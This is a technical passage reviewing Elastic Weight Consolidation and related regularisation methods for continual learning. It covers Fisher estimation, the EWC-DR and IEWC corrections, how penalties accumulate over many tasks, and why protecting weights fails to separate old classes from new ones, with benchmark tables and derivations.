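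Squaring after averaging also changes the scale. If the slopes vary independently around zero, the square of an average over 128 images is about 128 times smaller than the average square, so $\lambda$ has to be about 128 times larger to compensate. On Split MNIST, van de Ven found that the best $\lambda$ for the minibatch version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact version. Copying $\lambda$ from a paper that computed the Fisher differently can therefore leave EWC with almost no penalty.

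The choice of version mattered much less when $\lambda$ was tuned for each one. All versions reached about 99% on Split MNIST, compared with 85.4% without a penalty. The table gives the results for Split CIFAR-10, a harder test, averaged over 30 runs.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Standard error | Total training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all images | 84.91 | 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 images per task | 84.57 | 0.72 | 668 |
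| Sampled label | 83.77 | 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.28 | 0.77 | 817 |
| Squared minibatch (128 images) | 83.38 | 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.53 | 1.34 | 627 |

Van de Ven recommends computing the exact Fisher, on fewer images if necessary. It scores 1.6 points higher than the empirical Fisher, but the standard error of that difference is about 1 point if the runs are independent. Even the crudest version achieves about 90% of the exact Fisher's gain over no penalty. The test is task-incremental, with five tasks of two classes each, so the network only chooses between two classes at a time.

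### The cost of a large label set

The exact Fisher takes one gradient per class for each image. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a single pass over the 1.28 million training images therefore needs about 1.28 billion gradients, the same number as 1,000 epochs of training. At the speed implied by the times in the table, this would take well over a month on the same graphics card, even if ImageNet's larger images took no longer to process. If the classes arrive in ten equal tasks and the sum covers only the classes seen so far, the total is still about 700 million gradients. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, concludes that this amount of computation limits the exact method to networks with few outputs.

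Using fewer images avoids most of the computation. Five hundred images and 1,000 classes require only half a million gradients. But van de Ven's 500 images included 250 per class, whereas a task of 100 ImageNet classes would have five per class, and his result doesn't show that five are enough.

Sampling one label per image takes little compute however many classes there are, but the estimate becomes very noisy when the network is confident. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 99% on each of 500 images. About 495 of the sampled labels will be correct and contribute almost nothing, so the estimate depends on the other five or so, and its standard error is about 45% of its value. The remaining low-compute methods use the true labels, and they have a different problem with confident networks.

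### Importances that vanish

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang trace EWC's poor scores to incorrectly measured importances. If the network predicts the correct class with probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's logit is $p-1$, which approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 1. EWC computes its importances on the images the network has just learned, so the better the network has learned them, the less EWC protects the weights used to classify them.

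At 99% confidence, the empirical entry for the correct class's logit is $(1-0.99)^2 = 0.0001$. The exact entry is $p(1-p) = 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, which is 99 times larger. At 99.9% confidence the ratio is 999.

The two versions would agree if the network's confidence matched its accuracy. One wrong answer in every 100 images would add about 0.98 to the empirical Fisher's sum and bring the average back to 0.0099. But a network that has fitted its training set makes almost no errors on it, so this contribution is mostly missing.

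The exact entry also vanishes, though more slowly, but this isn't a measurement error. In the output layer, the exact Fisher equals the curvature of the loss, and the loss is almost flat around a confident prediction. It gets steeper as the prediction becomes less confident. With two classes, lowering the correct logit by 4.6 takes the network from 99% to 50% confidence and raises the loss by 0.68. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for the same change is only 0.10 using the exact entry and 0.001 using the empirical entry.

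A larger $\lambda$ could make up for importances that are all too small by the same factor. Liu and Chang report numbers that help check whether the factor is the same. They computed importances from all the CIFAR-100 training images of class 2 and summed them over each class's output row.

| Method | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 (correct) | Class 3 | Class 4 | Correct class's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
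| EWC | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.219 | 0.136 | 0.018 | 56% |
| MAS | 14.44 | 8.53 | 25.48 | 10.26 | 18.08 | 33% |
| EWC-DR | 5.30 | 6.55 | 41.38 | 2.51 | 11.12 | 62% |

EWC-DR, the corrected version of EWC, gives the correct class's row 189 times as much importance as EWC does, but the row's share of the total is similar in the two methods, at 62% and 56%. Within these five rows, both methods therefore give the correct class most of the importance, and they differ mostly in scale. EWC-DR works best with a $\lambda$ of 10,000 to 20,000. To constrain that row as strongly, EWC would need a $\lambda$ of roughly 2 to 4 million.

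$\lambda$ can't correct the imbalance between images. An image that the network classifies with 90% confidence contributes 100 times as much to the empirical entry as one it classifies with 99% confidence, so EWC mainly protects whatever the network has learned least well. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) found that the contributions of individual CIFAR-100 images differed by a factor of more than 1,000 between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

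Wiest also trained a small two-class network on artificial data and deliberately mislabelled 5% of the examples. Those examples accounted for 78% of the sum of the empirical Fisher's diagonal, so EWC would have mostly protected the network's handling of mislabelled data.

This imbalance also limits how large $\lambda$ can be, because training diverges when the penalty is too strong. A $\lambda$ large enough to protect the weights that well-learned images depend on may make training unstable for the weights with the largest importances.

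### Why MAS protects the wrong classes

MAS doesn't use the loss, so its importances don't vanish when the network is confident. In the form that Liu and Chang analyse, the importance of a weight in the output row of class $k$ is the size of its feature multiplied by $|z_k|/\lVert z\rVert$, where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $\lVert z\rVert$ is the length of the logit vector. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the logit, very negative logits also lead to high importances.

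If three classes have logits of 6, 0 and −8, the network gives the first a probability of 99.75% and the third less than one in a million. But MAS assigns an importance of 0.8 to the third class's row and 0.6 to the first's. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection, because small changes to the row of such an unlikely class barely affect the probabilities, and protecting it makes new tasks harder to learn. In the table above, MAS gives the correct class only a third of the importance.

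MAS also depends partly on the overall level of the logits, which has no effect on what the network predicts. Adding 8 to every logit leaves all the probabilities the same but changes the ratings to 0.87, 0.50 and 0.

Still, MAS usually scores well above EWC in Liu and Chang's benchmarks. They suggest this is because MAS's importances don't vanish. Protecting irrelevant rows too much seems to do less harm than protecting everything too little.

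### Reversing the logits

The repair in EWC-DR takes one extra line of code. When computing importances after each task, the program multiplies all the logits by −1 before the softmax, then computes the cross-entropy loss with the true labels and squares the gradients as before. Training and testing use the ordinary logits.

Reversal turns a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one, where the loss has a large slope. If $\tilde p_c$ is the probability of the correct class after reversal, the entry for that class's logit is $(1-\tilde p_c)^2$. With two classes, $1-\tilde p_c$ equals the correct class's original probability $p$. The three measures then compare as follows.

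| Probability of the correct class | Empirical Fisher | Exact Fisher | Reversed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.998 |

The entry now grows with the model's confidence, and nearly all well-learned images count about equally. But it no longer estimates the curvature of the old loss, so the Bayesian derivation of EWC does not support EWC-DR, which has to be justified by its results.

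Liu and Chang also say that reversal avoids redundant protection, because the reversed probabilities of the wrong classes stay small. When the network is confident, those probabilities add up to nearly 1, so each is small only if the total is spread over many classes. With ten classes and equal logits for the nine wrong ones, each wrong class gets an importance entry of about 0.012, which is negligible. With the logits of 6, 0 and −8, the reversed softmax gives almost all its probability to the third class, which is the least likely. EWC-DR then protects that class as strongly as the correct one, much as MAS does.

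The slope of the reversed loss shows what the method measures:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial\theta}-\sum_j \tilde p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial\theta}$$

EWC-DR measures how much a weight affects the gap between the correct logit and a weighted average of all the logits. The lowest logits count most in that average, so the classes most easily confused with the correct one count least. The figures for class 2 fit this. EWC gives 35% of the importance to class 3, which suggests that class 3 is the most likely wrong answer among the five, while EWC-DR gives it only 4%.

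### Scores after the repair

The table shows the final accuracy of EWC-DR in per cent and its lead, in percentage points, over ordinary EWC and over the best of online EWC, SI and MAS. The networks and layouts are the same as in the earlier results by Liu and Chang.

| Dataset and measure | Equal, 5 tasks | Equal, 10 tasks | Equal, 20 tasks | Large first, 5 steps | Large first, 10 steps | Large first, 20 steps |
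|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: EWC-DR | 46.9 | 29.4 | 18.0 | 50.2 | 44.9 | 35.9 |
| Lead over EWC | 29.1 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 35.6 | 33.4 | 29.7 |
| Lead over best other | 17.4 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 14.9 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| ImageNet subset: EWC-DR | 54.8 | 35.0 | 17.2 | 66.2 | 58.9 | 43.4 |
| Lead over EWC | 34.0 | 24.4 | 11.9 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Lead over best other | 9.5 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 30.4 |
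| Tiny-ImageNet: EWC-DR | 28.7 | 21.5 | 12.1 | 38.2 | 31.4 | 23.6 |
| Lead over EWC | 8.5 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 28.5 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
| Lead over best other | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 5.1 |

EWC-DR has the highest score in all 18 comparisons. On ten equal tasks from CIFAR-100, its accuracy on the 90 old classes must be between 22% and 33%, while EWC's must be between 1% and 12%. Both methods ignore interactions, so interactions can't explain the difference.

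EWC-DR is competitive with more recent methods that store no images, but does not outperform them overall. In a single-seed comparison on CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, Liu and Chang report an average accuracy of 49.6% for EWC-DR, a little below FeTrIL and PASS and above SSRE. With twenty tasks, EWC-DR's accuracy falls to 35.3%, and FeTrIL's lead over it grows from 2.5 points to 7.9.

Liu and Chang also tested EWC and EWC-DR on a pretrained model that combines images and text. It learned four tasks in turn: answering questions about images (VQAv2), judging statements about pairs of photographs (NLVR2), deciding whether an image supports a sentence (SNLI-VE) and multiple-choice reasoning about scenes (VCR). By the end, accuracy on NLVR2 had fallen from about 73% to 52.1% with EWC, close to the 50% implied for the model before it learned the task. With EWC-DR it was 66.5%. Accuracy over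 all four tasks was 43.0% with EWC and 52.6% with EWC-DR, and both methods learned each new task about equally well. The experiment is evidence that EWC-DR forgets less, but each task is scored separately, so it doesn't test whether the model can tell classes from different tasks apart.

### How much comes from later classes?

The biggest gains come when the first task is large. In that setting, a network that stopped training after the first task would already get about 42% on the ImageNet subset and 38% on CIFAR-100, and almost any stronger penalty would move EWC towards those figures.

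On the ImageNet subset with five later steps, EWC-DR learns later classes as well as preserving the first task. Even if it classified every image of the first 50 classes correctly, those classes would contribute only 50 points to its final accuracy of 66.18%. The other 50 classes must therefore contribute at least 16 points, which requires an accuracy of at least 32% on them. If accuracy on the first 50 classes started at the 84.4% that Zhou and colleagues measured and did not improve, the later classes must contribute about 24 points, which requires an accuracy of about 48%.

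The other results with a large first task are weaker evidence that the network learned from later classes. On the ImageNet subset, later classes contribute at least 9 points with ten steps and at least 3 with twenty. On CIFAR-100, they contribute at least 0.2 points with five steps, but may contribute nothing with more steps. On Tiny-ImageNet, the first 100 of the 200 classes could supply up to 50 points, so none of the scores proves that the network learned anything from the later classes, although it probably did.

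The equal splits are better evidence that the repair works, because a model that remembers only the first task scores low on them. With ten tasks, the repair's lead over EWC is smaller but still between 10 and 24 points.

### An exact Fisher on 100 classes

Ordinary EWC may have done badly in these comparisons because its penalty was too weak, or because its estimate of the Fisher was poor. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, which squares minibatch gradients computed with true labels, and their listing for EWC-DR does the same. They report a search over $\lambda$ only for EWC-DR, and they have no baseline that uses the exact Fisher or sampled labels.

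In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes. They computed the exact diagonal Fisher from all the training images of each task and chose $\lambda$ by a grid search. When the network had to choose among all 100 classes, EWC reached 8.24% accuracy, compared with 7.71% for plain sequential training and 49.78% for training on all the tasks together. The standard errors for EWC and sequential training are about 0.2 points, so the gain may well be chance. When the network was told which task each image came from, EWC scored 76.34%, compared with 61.43% without a penalty.

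The exact importances worked well within tasks but did almost nothing to help the model choose among all classes. This rules out the simplest measurement explanation, that EWC fails only because researchers don't compute the Fisher as its derivation specifies.

In this experiment, the convolutional layers came from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and stayed frozen, so the penalty applied only to the two large layers above them and the output layer. The softmax included all 100 classes from the start, so training on each new task could lower the logits of old classes. Van de Ven and colleagues report that freezing the layers did not harm any method and that limiting the softmax to the classes seen so far made little difference.

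The exact Fisher's failure is compatible with the gains of EWC-DR, because the exact Fisher also shrinks when the network is confident. Liu and Chang may have found a better measure of importance than the Fisher, though they present it as a correction to how EWC estimates importance.

### Keeping the direction and removing the scale

Wiest offers a different correction, called improved EWC (IEWC). For each image, it divides the squared slope of every weight by the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the logits:

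$$\Omega_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\frac{s_i(x,y_x)^2}{\sum_k(p_k-y_k)^2+\tau}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\tau$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With two classes and no $\tau$, the entry for the correct logit is 0.5 at any confidence. With the logits of 6, 0 and −8, the first two classes get 0.5 each and the third gets almost nothing. IEWC therefore protects the gap between the correct class and the most likely wrong class, whereas EWC-DR protects the gap to the least likely class. In practice $\tau$ is 1% of the median squared length, so images whose squared length is far below the median still lose most of their influence.

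Wiest compared the methods on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Plain sequential training reached 29.0%, EWC 59.8%, EWC-DR 56.9% and IEWC 63.3%. EWC-DR did better than EWC on a segmentation benchmark, where the network labels every pixel and learns 15 classes and then 5 more. EWC scored 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above the 0.092 of sequential training, while EWC-DR scored 0.308 and IEWC 0.468. Reversing the logits can therefore help a great deal where EWC fails, but it can also make results worse where EWC already works.

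These scores come from the best configuration of each method. In a stricter test on ImageNet-R, Wiest chose $\lambda$ separately for EWC and IEWC on validation data, then tested each once on ten class orders. IEWC beat EWC by 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1. EWC-DR beat EWC by much more, 10 to 55 points, on the 100-class datasets, where EWC had no reported tuning. The benchmarks differ too much to tell how much of that larger gap is due to tuning. Settling this would require comparing the exact Fisher, EWC-DR and IEWC on the same 100 classes, with a separate search over $\lambda$ for each, which none of these studies did.

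## What happens to the penalty as tasks accumulate?

The derivation of EWC covers two tasks, but a network learning the last of ten tasks has nine earlier ones to protect. Even if each task's importance weights are correct, the combined penalty may become so strong that the network can hardly learn anything new.

### One penalty or several

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest two ways to handle a third task. One is to keep a separate penalty for each old task, and the other is to merge them, since the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic. With separate penalties, the loss for task $T$ is

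$$L_T(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{t<T}\sum_i F_{t,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{t,i})^2$$

EWC adds a quadratic penalty for each earlier task, which pulls every weight toward the value it had when that task ended. Storage therefore grows with every task. For a sequence of 50 tasks, *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina et al., 2018) reports 11.1 million parameters for EWC, although the network has only 217,000.

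Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that separate penalties don't follow from the Bayesian derivation. The weights at the end of task B already reflect task A, because training on B penalised moves away from A's solution. Another penalty around A's solution counts A's data twice. Repeating the Laplace approximation after each task leads instead to a single penalty around the latest weights, with the importances summed:

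$$L_T(\theta)+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\Big(\sum_{t<T}\lambda_t F_{t,i}\Big)(\theta_i-\theta^*_{T-1,i})^2$$

This version stores only the latest weights and a running sum, however many tasks there are.

An example with one weight shows the double counting. Suppose tasks A, B and C have equally curved losses with minima at different values of the weight. Training on all three together would set the weight to the average of the three minima, as does the single penalty with a strength of 1. With separate penalties, the final value is a weighted average of the minima in which A counts for a half, B for a sixth and C for a third. Huszár adds that a larger $\lambda$ for later tasks can offset this bias, so the bias may never appear in experiments that tune $\lambda$.

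Online EWC, which Schwarz and colleagues introduced, also uses one penalty but lets old importances fade:

$$F^*_t=\gamma F^*_{t-1}+F_t$$

The next task's penalty uses $\gamma F^*_t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The method also rescales each task's Fisher information to a common size, so that no task dominates just because its importances are large.

A single penalty no longer ties the weights to the values they had after the earliest tasks. To test the effect, Schwarz and colleagues trained a very small network on five permuted MNIST tasks. With 500 or 1,000 updates per task, separate penalties preserved the older tasks better than online EWC's single penalty did. With 10,000 updates, separate penalties made it harder to retain the most recent tasks. The running sum also combines importances measured at different settings of the weights, so some of those importances are out of date.

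### One weight over ten tasks

Suppose every task has a curvature of 1 and the method sums the importances at a strength of 1. After $k$ tasks the weight is at $\theta_k$ and its importance is $k$. If the next task's minimum is at $m$, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-m)^2+\tfrac{k}{2}(\theta-\theta_k)^2$$

and the weight stops where the two slopes cancel:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\frac{m-\theta_k}{k+1}$$

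The second task therefore moves the weight 50% of the way to its own optimum, the tenth task 10% and the hundredth 1%. If the weight is at 0 after nine tasks and the tenth task's optimum is at 1, the weight stops at 0.1, and the tenth task's loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.405.

In this example the small step is correct, because one weight can't suit all ten tasks and the average is the best compromise. But a network has many weights, and joint training can often find a setting that suits every task. The sum becomes harmful when the importances overestimate how tightly each old task constrains a weight, because these errors add up as tasks accumulate. A diagonal penalty leads to this overestimate when a change in one weight can be offset by a change in another.

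With a general penalty strength $\lambda$, the weight moves $1/(1+\lambda k)$ of the way. The table compares three strengths with online EWC and with a version that averages the importances instead of summing them. The weight's final value is a weighted average of the ten optima, and the last column gives the first task's share.

| Penalty | Move towards 2nd task's optimum | Move towards 10th task's optimum | First task's share after ten tasks |
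|---|---|---|---|
| Summed, λ = 1/9 | 90% | 50% | 0.002% |
| Summed, λ = 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Summed, λ = 9 | 10% | 1.2% | 74% |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 | 53% | 15% | 6% |
| Averaged, λ = 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |

If the penalty is weak enough for the tenth task to move the weight halfway toward its own optimum, the second task nearly erases the first, but a penalty strong enough to protect the first task leaves almost no room for the tenth. Online EWC guarantees some new learning, since the weight always moves more than $1-\gamma$ of the way toward the new optimum, but it forgets the oldest tasks. Averaging keeps the amount of new learning constant and forgets the oldest tasks even faster.

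### Forgetting and intransigence

In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) introduced the term intransigence for the inability to learn a new task, along with the measure that Zhou and colleagues later used. They also varied the penalty strength, $\lambda$, to see how intransigence trades off against forgetting. When they raised $\lambda$ for EWC from 3 to 300,000 on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, forgetting fell by 11 points and intransigence rose by 14. Accuracy was 28.9% at $\lambda = 3$, 34.1% at 300 and 33.7% at 300,000. On split MNIST, a 100,000-fold increase in $\lambda$ reduced forgetting by 6 points, raised intransigence by 14 and lowered accuracy by about a point.

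Those runs apparently used exemplars, since their accuracies match those of the EWC versions that did. SI's results on CIFAR-100 hardly changed across a similar range of penalty strengths, so the trade-off is clearer in some settings than in others.

Without exemplars, EWC reached 23.1% on CIFAR-100 with only 3 points of forgetting, but its intransigence was 17 points. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, EWC forgot 73 points on the same dataset and ended at 12.4%. The two studies used different networks and different versions of EWC, but together they show that this kind of penalty can either hinder learning of new tasks or fail to prevent forgetting of old ones.

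Accumulated importances can't explain the high intransigence in the first study. Chaudhry and colleagues used a version of EWC that updates its importances at every training step and gives 90% of the weight to the current minibatch, so the importances from earlier tasks fade within a few steps. A stiff penalty isn't the only cause either. When they added 25 exemplars per class to SI without changing the penalty's strength, its intransigence on CIFAR-100 dropped from 20 points to −3. The exemplars let the network compare new classes with old ones.

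Schwarz and colleagues tested for accumulation more directly, using Atari games. They trained a network on between one and five games with EWC, then measured its score on a new game relative to a network trained on that game alone. The score was 55% after one earlier game and 54% after five, while fine-tuning scored 117% and 98%. They conclude that accumulated penalties constrain the network too much. EWC clearly constrained the network, but accumulation should have lowered its scores as games were added, and they stayed almost flat, with most of the drop in score already present after a single penalty.

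### Averaging and capping the importances

Summed importances can also make training unstable. Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, relate this instability to the learning rate $\eta$. At each update, the penalty pulls a weight back by $\eta\lambda F$ times its distance from the old value. If $\eta\lambda F$ is above 1, the weight overshoots the old value, and if it is above 2, the penalty alone makes training diverge. If each task added 0.3 to $\eta\lambda F$ for some weight, that weight would start to overshoot after four tasks and diverge after seven.

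Lowering $\lambda$ until it is safe for the few largest importances leaves weights of middling importance almost unconstrained, because the distribution of importances has a long tail. Maltoni and Lomonaco therefore divide the summed Fisher by the number of tasks and cap the result at 0.001. By their rule, the largest safe $\lambda$ is then $1/(0.001\,\eta)$.

Averaging alone would dilute the importance of a weight that matters to only one task, but the cap can compensate for this. A weight with an importance of 0.01 for one task and zero for nine others still averages 0.001, the maximum the cap allows. After three tasks, about one weight in a thousand had reached the cap.

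The table compares the strengths they used with the limits their rule implies. They pretrained two image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, on ImageNet and then trained them on CORe50, a set of videos of 50 household objects. The third network is smaller and was pretrained on CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | Learning rate after first task | Limit on λ | λ used | Largest ηλF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
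| CaffeNet, CORe50 | 0.000025 | 40 million | 50 million | 1.25 |
| GoogLeNet, CORe50 | 0.000035 | 29 million | 34 million | 1.19 |
| Small network, CIFAR-100 | 0.00002 | 50 million | 80 million | 1.6 |

All three penalty strengths exceed the limit, so the weights at the cap could overshoot, but the product stays below 2. A strong penalty allows only small steps, and the learning rates are also 40 to 57 times lower than for the first task.

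With these changes, Maltoni and Lomonaco got EWC to learn new classes from task to task, which they could not do reliably with the original version. On CORe50 the first task has ten classes and the other eight have five each. GoogLeNet kept improving for most of the sequence, but CaffeNet levelled off after five or six tasks. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, EWC and SI levelled off after six or seven, while Maltoni and Lomonaco's own methods kept improving.

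The plateau has been attributed to a lack of weights that are still free to change. It also seems to depend partly on the type of layer. CaffeNet has two large fully connected layers near its output, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. Removing them improved EWC's accuracy by a few points, even though it made the network less powerful.

Tests of Learning without Forgetting show that a fixed strength can also become too weak. The method's distillation term does not grow with the number of tasks. When that term made up half of the total loss throughout, it protected old classes adequately at first but later let the network forget too much. At 80%, it prevented the network from learning the classes of the second to sixth tasks properly. Increasing the term's share over the sequence solved this. A summed EWC penalty already grows as tasks accumulate, so it may need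 the opposite adjustment.

### How fast a fixed network loses room

Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, derive the loss of learning ability for a network with more than one weight. They adapt a calculation from the supplement to the published EWC paper to argue for a method that adds neurons as tasks arrive. Each task consists of one random input pattern, which the network must associate with one of two outcomes. A hidden layer turns the pattern into $M$ features, and EWC trains only the output weights. After $t$ tasks, the fraction of the new association that enters the weights is

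$$\frac{1}{t/M+1}$$

With $M=1$, this reduces to the $1/(t+1)$ of the single weight. Once $t$ is much larger than $M$, it is close to $M/t$, a power law, so doubling the number of tasks roughly halves the uptake. But the loss is small while tasks are far fewer than features. After nine tasks, a layer of 64 features would still take up 88% of a new association, and a layer of 512 would take up 98%.

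The derivation assumes that the patterns are random and unrelated, the hidden features never change, and the loss is the squared error. It also assumes that every task adds the same importance to every output weight and that the method sums these importances without decay. A CIFAR-100 task contains 5,000 related images instead of one random pattern, and the features change during training, so the percentages above are only a rough guide. They still show that a power law can have little effect within ten tasks.

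In their experiments, Raghunathan and colleagues use a moving average instead of the sum. After each task, they weight the new importances by 0.1 and the old average by 0.9. This penalty can't grow without limit, but it starts from zero. If all tasks had equal importances, it would reach 10% of its final size after one task, 65% after ten and over 99% after fifty.

In one set of experiments, networks of fixed size were trained on 50 and then 100 permuted MNIST tasks. The weights' remaining freedom to change was estimated by summing $1/(1+\lambda F)$ over all weights. This sum fell steadily in every network, though more slowly in larger ones, and accuracy fell with it. The method that adds neurons did better than a fixed network of about the same final size, but its accuracy was still only about 48% after 50 tasks.

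### Longer sequences and larger label sets

Adding classes makes the penalty accumulate only if it also adds tasks. Permuted MNIST has ten classes regardless of the number of tasks, so the losses on it come only from the length of the sequence. The number of classes also does not appear in the one-weight formula or the NORACL derivation. Splitting 100 classes into 20 tasks instead of 5 adds 15 sets of importances, but going from 100 to 200 classes while keeping ten tasks adds none.

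EWC can remain much more accurate than fine-tuning over a long sequence of tasks. Schwarz and colleagues trained networks on the characters of 50 alphabets, one alphabet per task. After one pass, average accuracy was 67% with EWC and 70% with online EWC, compared with 26% for fine-tuning and 88% for a separate network per alphabet. The test seems to have scored each alphabet separately, because fine-tuning would have scored close to the last task's share, about 2%, if the networks had needed to choose among all the alphabets' characters. In that easier setting, EWC kept most of its accuracy over 50 tasks.

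In an equal split, the fraction $1/(k+1)$ for the last task equals that task's share of the classes. EWC's accuracy on class-incremental benchmarks is close to the same number, but this match is not evidence for accumulation. An overly stiff penalty would leave the old classes intact and the newest ones poorly learned, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that EWC had lost most of what the network had learned about the old classes.

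Accumulation also can't explain why EWC forgets most of a large first task after learning a second, when the penalty contains only one set of importances. Masana and colleagues adjusted the penalty's strength for every task, which should have offset much of its growing stiffness, yet EWC still performed close to fine-tuning.

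## Why does protecting old weights not separate old classes from new ones?

A network can keep every weight that an old task needs and still assign that task's images to new classes. In the earlier example, the network classified a Siamese cat as a beagle although none of the weights that produce the cat logits had changed. *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Stoian and Filliat, 2019) makes a general argument from this point against relying on weight protection alone.

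### A comparison that no training step makes

The argument takes two tasks and supposes that the penalty works perfectly. To classify an image $x$ of old class $i$ correctly, the network needs

$$w_i\cdot f(x) > w_k\cdot f(x)\quad\text{for every other class } k$$

If $k$ is another old class, training on the first task establishes this inequality and, by assumption, the penalty preserves it. Nothing establishes it for a new class, because row $w_k$ does not exist during the first task and the image $x$ is no longer available during the second. The training loss therefore never contains the difference between these two logits for an old image, so no gradient can correct it.

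| Images | Against old classes | Against new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Trained in the first task, then protected | Never trained |
| New | Trained in the second task, if the softmax includes old classes | Trained in the second task |

This proves that protecting weights can't guarantee a correct classifier, which is weaker than proving that it must fail. Training on the second task can still change whether the missing inequality holds, because the new rows and the features move. Lesort and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that training cannot change the inequality if it is false at the start of that task. But training has no information about which way to move the rows and features to classify old images correctly, so the result is partly luck.

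Like EWC, Learning without Forgetting stores no images, but it reached 30.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, where EWC reached 13.1%. Neither method can compare old images with new ones during training, so the missing comparison can't be the whole reason that EWC ends so close to fine-tuning.

### Four points and four output rows

In a small example from the same paper, each image has two features, and the network is a single output layer. The first task has one image of class 0, with features (−1, 1), and one of class 1, with features (1, 1). Training produces the weight rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which the method then freezes. The second task has one image of class 2, with features (0, −2), and one of class 3, with features (−3, −2). Training produces the rows (1, 2) and (−1, 3) for these classes.

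| Image | Logit 0 | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 | Prediction, task named | Prediction, task not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Class 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Class 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 2 | 0 or 1 (tie) |
| Class 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

The paper points out the error in the top row, where the image of class 0 scores 4 for class 3 and only 1 for its own class. But all four predictions are wrong when the network must choose among all the classes, and all four are right when it is given the task. The new images are misclassified too, because training compared the new rows only with each other.

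The second feature explains the failure. It is 1 for both old images and −2 for both new ones, so it separates the tasks perfectly. But it is constant within each task, so training on either task alone does not teach the network to use it to separate them. The new rows happen to have positive weights on this feature, which raises the new classes' logits on old images and lowers them on new ones.

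This is inter-task confusion, which is a different fault from recency bias. If the new logits were too high everywhere, subtracting a constant from them would correct the predictions. Here, classifying the class 0 image correctly requires lowering the new logits by more than 3, while classifying the class 3 image correctly requires raising them by more than 6, so no single constant can correct both.

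Even with the old rows frozen, the network can classify all four images correctly if the new rows are (0, −2) and (−2, −1.5). But the second task's loss doesn't favor these rows over others that suit that task's own images.

Including the old classes in the softmax helps only with the new images. Suppose the new rows start at zero and the old ones stay frozen. Every update to row 3 then adds a positive multiple of the class 3 image, (−3, −2), or subtracts a positive multiple of the class 2 image, (0, −2). Both changes raise the class 3 logit on the class 0 image. As training drives the loss on the new images towards zero, row 3 keeps growing, and its logit on that old image eventually passes 1. The network then misclassifies the old image, even though it classifies both new images correctly.

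### Features that neither task needs

In a deep network, the same gap affects the feature extractor. If the first task is to tell white cats from black cats and the second is to do the same for dogs, coat colour is enough for both. Neither task rewards the network for learning the shapes that distinguish a white cat from a white dog. Even if a penalty preserves the coat-colour feature perfectly, the network will still confuse the two animals. Lesort and colleagues call this a feature selection problem and suggest that it may be why similar tasks cause more forgetting than dissimilar ones.

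One experiment tested the argument on three tasks of ten classes each: handwritten digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. When the network had a separate output layer for each task and was given the task label, EWC did much better than fine-tuning. When all 30 classes shared one output layer, EWC did almost as badly as fine-tuning. However, the penalty strength was chosen in the easier setting and not retuned for the harder one.

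They also drew two-dimensional maps of the features of 200 test images. Only the network that replayed old images clearly separated the three tasks. These maps distort distances, so they are only suggestive, but the result matches the argument's prediction.

### How new images push old logits down

If the softmax includes old classes, training on new images does more than leave a comparison out. De Haan and colleagues split the gradient for a new image into a part from the new classes and a part from the old ones:

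$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{new}}(p_c-\mathbf{1}_{c=y})\,\nabla_\theta o_c\;+\;\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{old}}p_c\,\nabla_\theta o_c$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{c=y}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The second sum is the interference term. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, so each new image lowers every old logit in proportion to the probability the network assigns to that class.

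Suppose the dog task has just begun, and the network gives a photograph of a beagle probabilities of 0.50 for Siamese, 0.20 for Persian, and 0.15 each for beagle and poodle. The slopes for the four logits are 0.50, 0.20, −0.85 and 0.15. The update therefore pushes the Siamese logit down two and a half times as hard as the Persian one, because the network gave Siamese two and a half times the probability.

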